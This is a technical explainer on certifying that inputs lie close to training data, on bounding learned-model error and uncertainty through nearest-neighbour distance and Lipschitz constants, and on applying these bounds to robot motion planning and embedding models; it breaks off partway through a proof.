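# Certifying that a test input is in distribution using nearest-neighbour distance bounds

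## What it means to certify that an input resembles the training data

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to a set of examples, called the training set. For instance, a classifier of handwritten digits is trained on thousands of images of the digits 0 to 9, each labelled with the correct digit. If it is then given a photograph of a truck, it will still return a digit, perhaps with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means trying to identify inputs unlike the training data before anyone relies on the model's answer.

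One family of methods finds the training example closest to the new input and multiplies the distance between them by a limit on how fast the model's output can change as its input changes. If the product is small, the model's output at the new input must be close to its output at the training example, and proving this doesn't require knowing the right answer for the new input. The proof is sound, but it is less clear whether an input that passes this test should be called "in distribution".

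### Basic terms

Statisticians treat training examples as random draws from a distribution, which specifies how probable each input is. For example, a fair die gives each face a probability of one sixth. Nobody can write down the distribution of digit images, and the training set is the main evidence of it. The support of a distribution is roughly the set of inputs it can produce (formally, the smallest closed set with probability 1). The die's support is its six faces. The support of the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 is the whole interval, so 1.2 lies outside it.

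In the strict sense, an input is "in distribution" if it is a new draw from the distribution behind the training data. In a weaker sense, it only has to resemble that data. The strict sense depends on where the input came from, which it may not be possible to tell from the input alone. For example, a roll of four can come from a fair die or a loaded one.

Resemblance needs a metric, a rule that assigns a distance to every pair of inputs. The distance is zero only for identical inputs, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third input never shortens it. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, call for a metric suited to the data, which for sentences means similarity of meaning rather than the number of edits. "The road is open" and "the road is not open" differ by one word but have opposite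 meanings. Engineers often measure distance between embeddings instead of raw inputs. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents an input in one of a network's layers. Two photographs of cats may have almost no pixel values in common and still have the embeddings (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.1), which are only 0.1 apart.

Given a metric, the nearest-neighbour distance of a test input is its distance to the closest training point. With training points at 1, 2 and 5, the test input 3.2 has a nearest-neighbour distance of 1.2.

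Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would reduce. After two tosses of a bent coin, its bias is still uncertain. A thousand more tosses would largely settle it, though the next toss would stay unpredictable. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty for neural networks is to train several models from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* (Park, Julistiono et al., 2023) describes disagreement among the models as a sign of high uncertainty. For example, the estimated uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature is higher if the models predict 5, 20 and 38 degrees than if they predict 19, 20 and 21.

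The last term is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which the distance between f(x) and f(y) is never more than L times the distance between x and y. The function x² has Lipschitz constant 2 on the interval from 0 to 1 and 20 on the interval from 0 to 10, but it has none on the whole line because its slope grows without bound. The constant therefore depends on both the function and the region, so an estimate made in one region may not hold in another.

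### Scores and certificates

Most OOD detectors compute a score that ranks inputs by how unusual they look. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes the standard procedure, which is to choose a threshold, accept inputs that score below it, and reject the rest. Nearest-neighbour distance is a popular score. Park and colleagues describe one method that uses the distance from the test input to the closest training point in embedding space, and another that averages the distances to the k closest points for robustness.

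By itself, a score does not prove anything about an input. Researchers evaluate it by running it on a benchmark of familiar and unfamiliar inputs and counting how often it ranks them correctly. A certificate is a check on one input that, if passed, proves a stated property under stated assumptions. A distance of 0.1 may be a score in one system and part of a certificate in another. It becomes part of a certificate when a theorem derives a useful conclusion from the input being within 0.1 of a training point.

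The theorem's conclusion is guaranteed only if its assumptions hold. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, contrast two ways of stating such assumptions. Probabilistic methods report an expected spread that depends on a statistical model of the data. Worst-case methods assume a known Lipschitz constant and bounded noise, and give a limit that no function satisfying those assumptions can exceed. If the assumed constant is too low, the limit is no longer guaranteed, and the reported number does not reveal the problem.

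### The argument in three steps

The reasoning behind nearest-neighbour certificates runs as follows.

1. The test input lies within a distance r of some training point.
2. Any function with Lipschitz constant L, including an uncertainty estimate, therefore differs by at most L times r between the two.
3. The test input is in distribution.

Suppose a model predicts the temperature along a metal rod from measurements at 1, 2 and 5 metres, and also returns an uncertainty in degrees. Suppose this uncertainty has a Lipschitz constant of 2 degrees per metre and equals 0.3 degrees at the 2-metre mark. A query at 2.1 metres is 0.1 metres from the nearest training point, so its uncertainty can differ from 0.3 by at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 degrees and must lie between 0.1 and 0.5 degrees. A query at 3.4 metres is 1.4 metres from the nearest training point, so its uncertainty can differ from 0.3 by up to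 2.8 degrees. It could be anything up to 3.1 degrees, a range that is valid but too wide for most people to act on.

The model's error can be bounded in the same way. Suppose the true temperature and the prediction each change by at most 2 degrees per metre, and the model is off by at most 0.1 degrees at the 2-metre mark. Between 2 and 2.1 metres, the true temperature and the prediction can each change by up to 0.2 degrees in opposite directions, so the error at 2.1 metres is at most 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5 degrees. Ataei and colleagues give this as the "trivial" bound, which is twice the Lipschitz constant times the nearest-neighbour distance, plus an allowance for noise.

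*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) uses the Lipschitz constant of the error, meaning the difference between the true function and the learned one. By the triangle inequality, the error at the new point is at most the error at the training point plus that constant times the distance. If the error on the rod changes by no more than 0.5 degrees per metre, the limit at 2.1 metres drops from 0.5 to 0.15 degrees. The gain can be large when the model follows the truth closely, because the difference between the two functions then changes little from point to point. The difficulty is finding the Lipschitz constant of a function whose values are known only at the sampled points.

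The reasoning so far is valid, but the second step only limits how much the uncertainty estimate changes. It doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. An uncertainty estimate that is zero everywhere has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and satisfies the bound at every distance. The implication also holds in only one direction. If the uncertainty at the test input differs from the uncertainty at every training point by more than L times r, then no training point lies within r. But equal uncertainties don't show that two points are close, since a smooth function can take the same value at points far apart.

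A detector that measures distance between embeddings needs close embeddings to come from close inputs. An ordinary Lipschitz bound on the network guarantees only the converse, that close inputs have close embeddings. Liu and colleagues therefore ask for a bi-Lipschitz map, which neither stretches nor shrinks distances beyond fixed factors. If the map shrinks no distance below half its original size, two embeddings 0.1 apart must come from inputs at most 0.2 apart. Without such a lower bound, a network can map very different inputs to nearly the same embedding, a fault known as feature collapse.

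Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The embeddings of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, because training had never required the network to learn the features that distinguish them. A detector that measured distance to the centre of each class in embedding space scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This detector did not use distance to the nearest training image, but changing the distance rule will not separate embeddings that overlap.

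The third step, which concludes that the input is in distribution, cannot be derived from the first two. Those steps concern distances and slopes, namely that the input is within r of a training point and that the function changes by at most L times r. In the strict sense, "in distribution" describes the random process that produced the input, and no quantity in the first two steps refers to that process. One way to close the gap is to define "in distribution" as "within r of a training point", which is legitimate and gives the weaker sense of the term an exact meaning. The other is to add an assumption about where OOD inputs can lie.

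### Points on and off a circle

Suppose the data are points drawn uniformly at random from a circle of radius 1, and the training set contains 50 of them. The support is the circle, a curve with no thickness. The detector accepts any input within 0.1 of a training point.

A point 0.1 outside the circle, straight out from one of the training points, has a nearest-neighbour distance of exactly 0.1, so the detector accepts it and every Lipschitz bound from the previous section applies to it. But the distribution gives zero probability to a whole neighbourhood of this point, not just to the point itself, as it would for any single point on a continuous curve. In the strict sense, the detector has therefore made a miss, meaning that it has accepted an out-of-distribution input.

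A genuine new draw lies on the circle, but it may fall in a gap between the 50 training points, which were drawn at random. Aaron, Cholaquidis and Cuevas (2017), in *Detection of low dimensionality and data denoising via set estimation techniques*, use the standard formula for the chance that no training point falls in a given ball, (1 − p)^n, where p is the ball's probability and n is the number of training points. A ball of radius 0.1 around a point on the circle covers about 3.2% of the circumference, and 0.968^50 is about 0.2. About one genuine draw in five is therefore farther than 0.1 from all the training data, and the detector rejects it as a false alarm. If the 50 points were evenly spaced, this would not happen, because nowhere on the circle would be farther than 0.063 from one of them.

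Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Raising it to 0.2 cuts false alarms to about 4%, but the detector then accepts points twice as far off the circle. More training data reduces only the false alarms. With 500 training points and a threshold of 0.1, false alarms practically vanish, but the detector still accepts the point just outside the circle, which now has other neighbours along the curve almost as close as its nearest one.

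This detector accepts a union of balls around the training points, a region long studied in statistics as the Devroye–Wise estimator of a distribution's support. The region converges to the support as data accumulate only if the radius shrinks, so a detector with a fixed radius never converges. The radius must also shrink slowly enough for the balls to keep covering the support. *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (2021) gives the condition that, for n points in d dimensions, the radius must tend to zero more slowly than n to the power −1/d, a rate that is already very slow when d is large.

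Whether a point is in distribution also depends on what one assumes about noise, even when the training set and the distance stay the same. Aaron and colleagues distinguish a noiseless model, in which the data lie exactly on the curve, from a noisy one, in which the support is a band of some width around it. If the band extends 0.15 to either side of the circle, the point 0.1 outside the circle belongs to the support, and accepting it is correct. Under the noiseless model, accepting the same point is a mistake.

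The third step would hold if every OOD input lay farther than some distance τ from the support. Training points belong to the support, so an input within τ of a training point could not be OOD. If the training set also had no large gaps, so that every point of the support lay within τ of a training point, the detector with threshold τ would make no mistakes. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) calls this separated case Far-OOD detection and constructs a detector for it. Separation is plausible for a digit classifier that might have to reject photographs of trucks. It is much less plausible for a system that has to reject a 7 scanned so badly that it looks like a 1, and an adversary who slightly alters genuine inputs has no reason to preserve it.

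The choice of nearest-neighbour distance over another summary of distance affects which inputs count as close to the data. Liu and colleagues use the average distance to the training domain in their formal definition of a distance-aware model, while Ataei and colleagues use the minimum. If the data are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the centre is exactly 1 away from every possible data point, while a point on the circle is on average 4/π, or about 1.27, away from the rest. By the average, then, the empty centre is closer to the data than any data point is. The minimum avoids this problem but relies on a single training point, which may be mislabelled or an outlier.

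### No agreed definition of "out of distribution"

Researchers do not agree on the definition in the third step. Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, write that they know of no universally accepted definition of an OOD sample, and that experts may classify the same sample differently. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the usual definition, a difference in distribution, and replace it with four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They worry that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

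Part of the disagreement is over which distribution counts. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, argues that for most tasks the distribution of labels should count, so an input is out of distribution when its true class does not occur in the training set. For systems that by design cannot transfer to other settings, such as game-playing agents, the survey uses the distribution of inputs. If a classifier has only seen black digits on white, a white 7 on a black background has a familiar label but is an unfamiliar input. A nearest-neighbour detector working on raw pixels would reject it, which a user who wanted the digit read would call a false alarm.

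Safety engineers use yet another boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) starts from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system's makers claim it is safe. If a car's makers claim safety only in daylight, but some night drives ended up in the training set, a night scene may lie very close to a training point and still be outside the domain.

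*Explanation Shift* (2023) applies the term OOD to whole data sets that come from a different distribution than the training data. That definition fits the strict sense well. You can tell that a die is loaded from 300 fours in a thousand rolls, but not from a single four. For single inputs, *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* notes that error-free detection is impossible in general once the supports of the two distributions overlap. A better metric can't solve this, because the same input can come from either distribution.

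Replacing distance with probability density and rejecting improbable inputs does not help either. Li and colleagues point out that an outlier may come from a sparse part of the training distribution, without any shift. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, report that rejecting low-density inputs has failed in deep learning. They argue instead for a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the input is under two distributions. The idea is sound, but it requires a stand-in for the OOD distribution, which a detector usually lacks.

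### What certificates prove instead

Researchers have no common definition to work from, so they have proved various other properties, several of which are called OOD detection or are closely related to it. The most useful property to an engineer is probably that the model's error is small. Knuth and colleagues, who work on robots, call the union of balls around their training points a trusted domain, because within it the learned model of the robot's motion stays within a known distance of the truth. They don't need a state in that domain to be a typical draw from the training distribution.

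Small uncertainty is a weaker property because it concerns the model's own estimate. For an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same task, the bound limits how much more the members can disagree at the test input than at its neighbour, but members that share a mistake will still agree. Nearness to the data is weaker still. It can be measured directly in the input space, while establishing it in an embedding space requires the bi-Lipschitz floor.

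A bounded false-alarm rate is a different kind of guarantee, since it limits how often errors occur across many inputs and doesn't certify any one input. A threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs rejects the other 5%, and the 95% figure doesn't limit how many out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs the threshold accepts. Atienza and colleagues fit their threshold to the largest nearest-neighbour distances within the training set, and formally define OOD inputs as those too far from the training data.

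Resistance to tampering concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the model err. Here a certificate is usually a radius within which no alteration can change the predicted class. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, compute it from the gap between a classifier's two highest scores. With scores of 4 and 1, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and ordinary straight-line distance, the radius is 3 divided by the square root of 2, or about 2.1. They are explicit that the certificate shows the prediction is stable but not that it is correct, since a model that is confidently wrong about an input stays so everywhere within the radius.

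*COMPLEX* (2026) gives the same warning about a certificate for nearest-neighbour classification, in which the test input takes the label of its closest training point. The theorem guarantees that the label has a positive margin over the alternatives and will not change under a disturbance of known size, but the label is still the neighbour's, "right or wrong". A digit classifier that answers 7 to every image has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so no tampering with the image can change its answer, yet it is wrong nine times in ten on a balanced set of digits. Park and colleagues likewise separate whether an input comes from the training distribution from whether models built on its embedding will predict accurately.

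## Bounding a learned model's error by distance to its data in robot control

A robot that plans its own movements needs a model to predict where each command will take it. Engineers can train this model on recorded steps, each consisting of the robot's state (such as its position and orientation), the command it received and the state that followed. A planner then uses the model to search for a series of commands that leads to the goal. This search makes the model's errors more dangerous than they would be on randomly chosen inputs. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021) warn in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* that a planner will exploit these errors and return paths that the real robot cannot follow.

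Knuth and colleagues let the planner use the model only where they can bound its error. They measure distance between state-command pairs, so a familiar state combined with an unfamiliar command counts as far from the data.

### From one training point to a region

Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the error function, the difference between the true next state and the predicted one. For a training pair z₀ and a new pair z, the bound introduced earlier reads:

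error at z ≤ error at z₀ + L × (distance from z to z₀)

A planner needs one limit for a whole region, and Knuth and colleagues obtain it by taking the worst case of each term. The greatest distance from any point of the region to its nearest training point is the covering radius, which they call the dispersion. If b is the covering radius and e is the largest training error in the region, the error anywhere in the region is at most:

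ε = L × b + e

In their one-dimensional example, the region is the interval from −1 to 2 and the learned model is a straight line. The error function has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1919, the covering radius is 0.3633 and the largest training error is 0.1161. Multiplying the Lipschitz constant by the covering radius gives about 0.07, and adding the training error gives a bound of 0.1859. Most of this comes from the training error, so more data would not lower the bound below 0.116 unless the model fitted better.

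Combining the widest gap with the worst training error is pessimistic, since the two may occur in different places. Chou and colleagues instead compute the one-point bound from every training point and keep the smallest, which doesn't always come from the nearest neighbour. For example, if L is 0.5, a training point 0.1 away with an error of 0.4 gives a bound of 0.45, while one 0.3 away with an error of 0.05 gives 0.2.

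### Estimating the constant

For any two recorded points, dividing the change in error by the distance between them gives a slope. L must be at least as large as the steepest of these slopes, and may well be larger.

Knuth and colleagues estimate L with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They draw a batch of random pairs of points, keep the steepest slope, and repeat this many times. They then fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to these maxima and take that end as the estimate of L. They run a goodness-of-fit test and add a safety margin based on the standard error of the fit. In a two-dimensional test, the fitted end was 0.117 and the margin about 0.0007.

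The margin is chosen so that each estimate is high enough with probability 0.975. The full method estimates three constants, one for the error and two for parts of the learned model, so the probability that all three estimates are high enough is 0.975³, or about 0.93. If they are, the guarantee covers every plan the robot executes in the region, whereas many other methods give a separate probability for each run.

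The figure of 0.93 deserves some caution because, as Knuth and colleagues point out, the theory holds only in the limit of infinitely large batches. A goodness-of-fit test can reject a bad fit, but passing it doesn't prove that the fit is right. Random pairs may also miss a small region where the error changes steeply, in which case the fitted curve won't show it. The method also assumes that the true system is deterministic. If the same command from the same state led to two different outcomes, the slope between the two recordings would be infinite.

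### Keeping the robot inside the trusted domain

Before drawing the balls that make up the trusted domain, Knuth and colleagues discard the training points where the model's error is unusually large, which lowers the largest training error but shrinks the domain. They then increase the balls' radius r until it exceeds ε, re-estimating L each time.

A robot near the edge of the domain could still leave it, because the model's prediction may be off by ε. The planner therefore accepts a state-command pair only if it lies within r − ε of some training point. Every point within ε of the accepted pair is then within r of that training point, and so inside the domain.

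This works only if r is larger than ε. Since the covering radius is at most r, ε is at most L × r + e, so r exceeds ε whenever r is greater than e / (1 − L). With the constants of the one-dimensional example, r would have to exceed 0.144. A radius of 0.3 would give an error limit of 0.174, and the planner would accept pairs within 0.126 of a training point. If L is 1 or more, the error limit grows at least as fast as the radius, and the procedure reports failure. The final check is an ordinary threshold on nearest-neighbour distance, except that the threshold follows from the error bound.

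An error of ε at every step could still add up over a long path. To prevent this, the robot measures its actual state after each step and computes the command that, according to the learned model, will take it from there to the next planned state. The robot ends up within ε of that state. By induction, it never strays more than ε from the plan. To avoid collisions, the planner keeps every planned state more than ε from any obstacle.

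The correction requires at least as many independent commands as state variables, and the corrected command must be within the robot's limits. The planner checks both conditions before adding a step.

Knuth and colleagues compared this planner with one that used learned models without the checks. All tests ran in simulation, and both planners corrected course along the way.

| System | Training points | Guaranteed limit | Worst deviation, trusted domain | Worst deviation, no checks |
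|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 9,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
| Six-dimensional quadrotor | 9 million | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 153 |
| Seven-joint robot arm | 2,475 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |

No run in the results table exceeded its limit. In a separate test, the arm had to move from below a table to above it, and the largest deviation over 20 plans was 0.107 against a limit of 0.111. The collision guarantee was weaker in this test because the program checked randomly chosen arm positions around each planned state and could have missed an obstacle.

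The error bound would have been of little use without the course corrections. Without them, the two-dimensional system deviated from its trusted plans by 12.8 on average, more than the 10.4 for the planner that ignored the trusted domain.

The quadrotor's 9 million training points are also sparse in the joint space of state and command. That space has 12 dimensions, so a regular grid of 9 million points would have fewer than four along each axis. The limit was small mainly because the error changed slowly across this space.

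### Fewer commands, and trips outside the data

Many machines have fewer commands than state variables. A car, for example, can't move directly sideways. Chou and colleagues handle such machines with a controller that makes nearby trajectories converge over time. This keeps the robot in a tube around the planned path, but the tube's width is harder to calculate because it depends on the model's error, which depends on how far the robot strays from the data, which in turn depends on the tube's width. They solve for the width and the error together, and tested the method on a simulated car, a quadrotor and a deformable object with 22 state variables.

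Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, object that a trusted domain requires dense data, and that robots with little data often have to leave the domain temporarily. They replace the Lipschitz constant with conformal prediction. This method sets aside some recorded steps, measures the model's errors on them, and uses a high quantile of those errors as the limit for the next error. In their weighted version, a recorded step counts for less the farther it is from the planned step.

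The user chooses an error rate α, and for a single planned step the limit on the model's error holds with probability at least 1 − α minus a "coverage gap". The gap depends on how much the distribution of errors at the new point differs from the distribution at the recorded points. The robot can plan steps away from the recorded data, but one can't tell from the recordings how much this weakens the guarantee without a further assumption about the errors.

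Distance to the data also affects the error limit through the weights. The method gives the new point its own weight and an infinite error. If the recorded steps are so far away that this weight makes up more than α of the total, the limit becomes infinite. With α at 0.05, the limit is finite only if the recorded steps together weigh at least 19 times as much as the new point.

### Tighter bounds through the layers of a network

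Ataei and colleagues work on a similar problem but look for a tighter bound inside the network. They start from the trivial bound, which is twice the Lipschitz constant times the distance to the nearest training point. For the function 10 cos(x), whose slope never exceeds 10, the trivial bound at a distance of half a unit is 2 × 10 × 0.5 = 10, which equals the function's maximum value.

The bound is so loose because it allows for the true function and the model diverging at the maximum rate all the way from the training point. DAREK, an earlier method by the same researchers, also accounts for how fast the slope can change. It applies to networks built from splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots. DAREK places the knots at training inputs, where the data give the true value.

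In the simplest case, the spline is a straight line between two knots and matches the true function at both. The error at a point between them is then at most half the largest absolute second derivative of the true function, multiplied by the distance to each knot. For 10 cos(x), the second derivative never exceeds 10 in absolute value, so if the knots are 1 apart, the bound halfway between them is 10/2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, an eighth of the trivial bound. In return, DAREK requires more knowledge of the true function, since the cubic splines in its experiments need a bound on the function's fourth derivative. If the spline doesn't match the true values at the knots, DAREK adds a term for that error.

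A network applies several functions in succession, and an error in an early one affects all the later ones. Suppose the truth consists of two stages, and the network has learned an approximation of each. The total error is at most:

error of the second stage + (Lipschitz constant of the second stage) × (error of the first stage)

DAREK applies this rule to every layer, so each layer's constant multiplies the errors from all earlier layers. K-DAREK, which Ataei and colleagues first posted in October 2025, applies it only once because its network has just two blocks. The first block contains a small ordinary network for each input coordinate and adds up their outputs. The second is a single layer of splines. During training, spectral normalisation limits the first block's Lipschitz constant by scaling down any weight matrix in it that stretches vectors by more than its allotted factor.

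K-DAREK limits the first block's error to its Lipschitz constant times the distance to the nearest knot, measured separately in each coordinate. Ataei and colleagues note that the nearest knot may come from a different training example in each coordinate. If the knots are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the point (0, 1) matches a knot in each coordinate, so the first block's error term is zero even though the nearest training point is 1 away. Any allowance for that distance has to come from the splines.

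This is valid if the true function has the same two stages as the network, with Lipschitz constants no larger than the assumed ones. That is a stronger assumption than assuming a Lipschitz constant for the whole function.

### Testing K-DAREK

In the first experiment, Ataei and colleagues trained DAREK and K-DAREK on 50 points of 10 cos(x) and repeated this ten times. The true value fell outside the predicted bound at 8.48% of test points for DAREK and 0.27% for K-DAREK. Better predictions don't explain the improvement, because K-DAREK had the higher mean squared error, 2.15 against 0.79. When the researchers added knots beyond the ends of the interval, the violation rates fell to 1.38% and zero, and K-DAREK became the more accurate of the two.

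Any bound can avoid violations if it is wide enough, as Ataei and colleagues acknowledge. In another experiment, they gave several methods 1,000 training points from cos(x) and about 200 adjustable parameters each. K-DAREK had no violations, but its bound averaged 2.07. Predicting 0 everywhere would guarantee an error of at most 1 without any data, because a cosine always lies between −1 and 1. An approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a spread along with each prediction, also had no violations, and its bound averaged 0.23. The exact Gaussian process's bound was far too narrow, averaging 0.02, and was violated at 36% of test points.

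K-DAREK did better when part of the data was missing. The researchers added a bump 10 units high to five different functions and removed all the training data around it. No method could predict the bump. K-DAREK's bound contained the true values throughout the gap for all five functions, while SNGP, a neural network with a Gaussian-process output layer, missed them at 64% to 79% of the points. K-DAREK's average bound in the gap ranged from 7 to 37.

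The bump also shows how an estimate of the Lipschitz constant from training data can be too low. In the simplest of the five cases, which has only the bump, the steepest slope is about 3.0 inside the gap but about 2.4 in the region with data, so the estimate would be about a fifth too low. K-DAREK's bound was loose enough to hold anyway, but a narrower bump of the same height would be steeper and could exceed the bound.

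Ataei and colleagues measured the effect of underestimating the constant on 10 cos(x) with some noise. With the full constant, the error exceeded the bound at 1.5% of test points, which they attribute to the noise. The rate rose to 6.6% with half the constant and 44.5% with a tenth of it. Meanwhile, the average bound shrank from 9.0 to 0.5, and the prediction error stayed at about 0.58. An engineer who looked only at accuracy and the width of the bound would probably have chosen the smallest constant, even though its bound failed most often.

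The last experiment is closest to robotics. A simulated car had to reach a goal among other cars without being given their driving rules. One controller planned a route ignoring the other cars. A second changed the first one's commands as little as possible to avoid them, assuming that its learned model of motion could be wrong by as much as the error bound. The researchers ran 50 trials at each of 27 combinations of noise in position, velocity and acceleration.

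The reported collision rate fell from 1.8% with DAREK (about eight collisions) to 1.1% with K-DAREK (about five) in the 450 trials with the least acceleration noise. The car reached its goal in 95.3% of these trials with both methods, because with K-DAREK it collided less but got stuck slightly more often. Over all 1,350 trials, there were roughly 18 collisions with DAREK and 10 with K-DAREK, a difference that could still be due to chance.

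### Choosing the smoothest model that fits

The bound also depends on the network's Lipschitz constant, which the engineer can control, unlike that of the true function. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2024) uses networks whose design caps this constant in advance. If the true function has constant K and the network has constant γ, the error function, which is their difference, has a constant of at most K + γ. The bound therefore doesn't require an estimate of the error function's slope, although K must still be known.

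In one test on a simulated linear system, networks with a capped Lipschitz constant and ordinary networks were almost equally accurate, with mean squared errors of 0.00540 and 0.00541. But the guaranteed error limit was 0.51 for the capped networks and 2.36 for the ordinary ones. The ordinary networks had a Lipschitz bound of about 19, compared with 2 for the capped ones.

Wei and colleagues also show that when a model predicts a long path without corrections, the limit on the deviation grows exponentially with time. With the capped network's figures, the limit is about 1.6 after one second and over 100 after three, so a good limit at each instant does not remove the need for the kind of feedback that Knuth and colleagues use.

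de Oliveira, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on Lipschitz-Minimal Interpolation*, go further and make smoothness the training objective. Among all functions that fit the data to within a tolerance, they choose one with the smallest possible Lipschitz constant. The true function also fits the data, provided the tolerance is at least as large as the noise. The chosen function therefore can't have a larger constant than the truth, and its error at any point is at most:

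2 × (Lipschitz constant of the truth) × (nearest-neighbour distance) + 2 × (tolerance)

This resembles the trivial bound of Ataei and colleagues. They had to assume that the model's constant is no larger than the true function's, but here this condition follows from how the model was chosen. A real network may not reach the exact minimum, but de Oliveira and colleagues prove that a sufficiently rich class of networks can come as close to it as desired, with a correspondingly small increase in the bound.

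The bound is linear in distance, so halving the covering radius halves the part of the bound that depends on the data. But for uniform random samples in n dimensions, halving the radius takes roughly 2ⁿ times as many points, or 8 times as many in three dimensions and about 4,000 times as many in twelve.

De Oliveira and colleagues tried the idea on a system with three state variables, using 527 noise-free training points. An ordinary network and a network trained to have a small Lipschitz constant both fitted the training data almost perfectly. On 10,000 test points, the largest error was 2.95 for the ordinary network and 0.34 for the other. In ten-second simulations of the system, the ordinary network could settle in the wrong resting state.

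The guarantee is much weaker than this result. The training points lie in a box measuring 4 by 20 by 4, and even if placed optimally, 527 points would have a covering radius of more than 0.52. The true constant is about 5.3, so the guaranteed limit on the error is at least 5.5, about 16 times the largest observed error.

### Why the truth has to enter the assumptions

These bounds limit how far the prediction can be from the real outcome, which a robot needs to know to avoid a wall. Many other tools for neural networks prove something about the network alone. Ataei and colleagues compare K-DAREK with one of them, CROWN, which calculates limits on a trained network's outputs over a given range of inputs. CROWN needs only the network's weights and assumes nothing about the real outcomes, so, like the certificates against tampering, it can't show that the outputs are correct.

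No finite data set can close this gap by itself, because the true function could spike to any height between two recorded points and still agree with every recording. A Lipschitz constant for the true function limits how steep such a spike can be. Engineers can cap a network's Lipschitz constant through its design, but data give only a lower limit on the true function's constant. In the three-variable system of de Oliveira and colleagues, the steepest slope between any two training points was 4.33, about 18% below the true constant. Computing the true constant required the system's equations, and a system with known equations does not need a learned model.

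Some systems have no such constant. When a robot's foot strikes the floor, its velocity can change almost instantly, and a tiny difference in height determines whether the contact happens in this time step or the next. Near such a contact, a recorded step may be arbitrarily close to the new one and still be little help in predicting what the robot will do. Ataei and colleagues state that their analysis doesn't apply directly to discontinuous outputs.

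## Bounding uncertainty at a test input by the uncertainty of its neighbour

Unlike a bound on a model's error, a bound on how much several models disagree requires no assumption about the truth, because it depends only on the models. Park and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for embedding models, which are networks that turn an image or a text into an embedding that other people can use in their own tasks. They first published the idea, called neighbourhood consistency, in the conference paper *Quantifying Representation Reliability in Self-Supervised Learning Models* (2024), and later extended it to cases where only one model is available.

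To get a prediction from an embedding, a user adds a head, a small network (often a single layer) that turns embeddings into answers for one task. One user may train a head to tell cats from dogs, another to tell indoor from outdoor scenes. Park and colleagues call an input's embedding reliable if the best heads for many such tasks predict well on it. Whoever releases the model usually doesn't know these tasks, so they look for a way to judge reliability without labels.

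### Why raw embeddings can't be compared

Theorem 1 of Park and colleagues shows that, for any test input, there are embedding models that place it far apart while the predictions of their best heads agree exactly. The distance between several models' embeddings of the same image can therefore fail completely as a measure of uncertainty, even though engineers use disagreement among ordinary classifiers for this purpose.

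Suppose one model maps images to points in the plane, with cats on the right and dogs on the left. A second model produces the same map rotated by 180 degrees. A cat at (1, 0) in the first model is then at (−1, 0) in the second, the farthest point from it on the unit circle. But the second model's head can classify points on the left as cats and points on the right as dogs, and the two systems will then give every image the same label.

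The proof works for any invertible linear map A from the second model's embedding to the first's. If g is the best head for the first model, then applying A followed by g is the best head for the second. If another head did better on the second model, applying the inverse of A followed by that head would do better than g on the first, which is a contradiction. The two systems therefore compute the same function, however far apart their embeddings are.

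Something similar happens in real networks. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, trained the image network ResNet-18 from three random seeds on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The same embedding coordinate had an average correlation of only 0.003 across seeds. When they used half of the test images to find the rotation or reflection that best aligned one network's embeddings with another's, the correlation on the other half rose to 0.813. Distances between pairs of images, which rotations and reflections don't change, had a cross-seed reliability of 0.823 without any alignment.

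### A shared neighbour as an anchor

Park and colleagues avoid the rotation problem by comparing the test input with a reference point, usually a training image, within each model separately. If the same reference point is close to the test input in every model, it can serve as an anchor between the models.

Suppose there are M embedding models, each with a head for the same task, and no head has a Lipschitz constant above L. Let σ be the standard deviation of the M predictions at the reference point. Theorem 2 states that if the test input lies within ε of the reference point in every model's embedding, then:

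variance of the predictions at the test input ≤ (√2 × L × ε + σ)²

The proof compares the models two at a time.

1. Each model's prediction changes by at most L × ε between the reference point and the test input, because its head has a Lipschitz constant of at most L.
2. Take any two models, and call the difference between their predictions at the reference point d. Each prediction can move by L × ε on the way to the test input, so the difference there is at most 2Lε + d.
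3. The square of that difference is at most 4L²ε² + 4Lεd + d².
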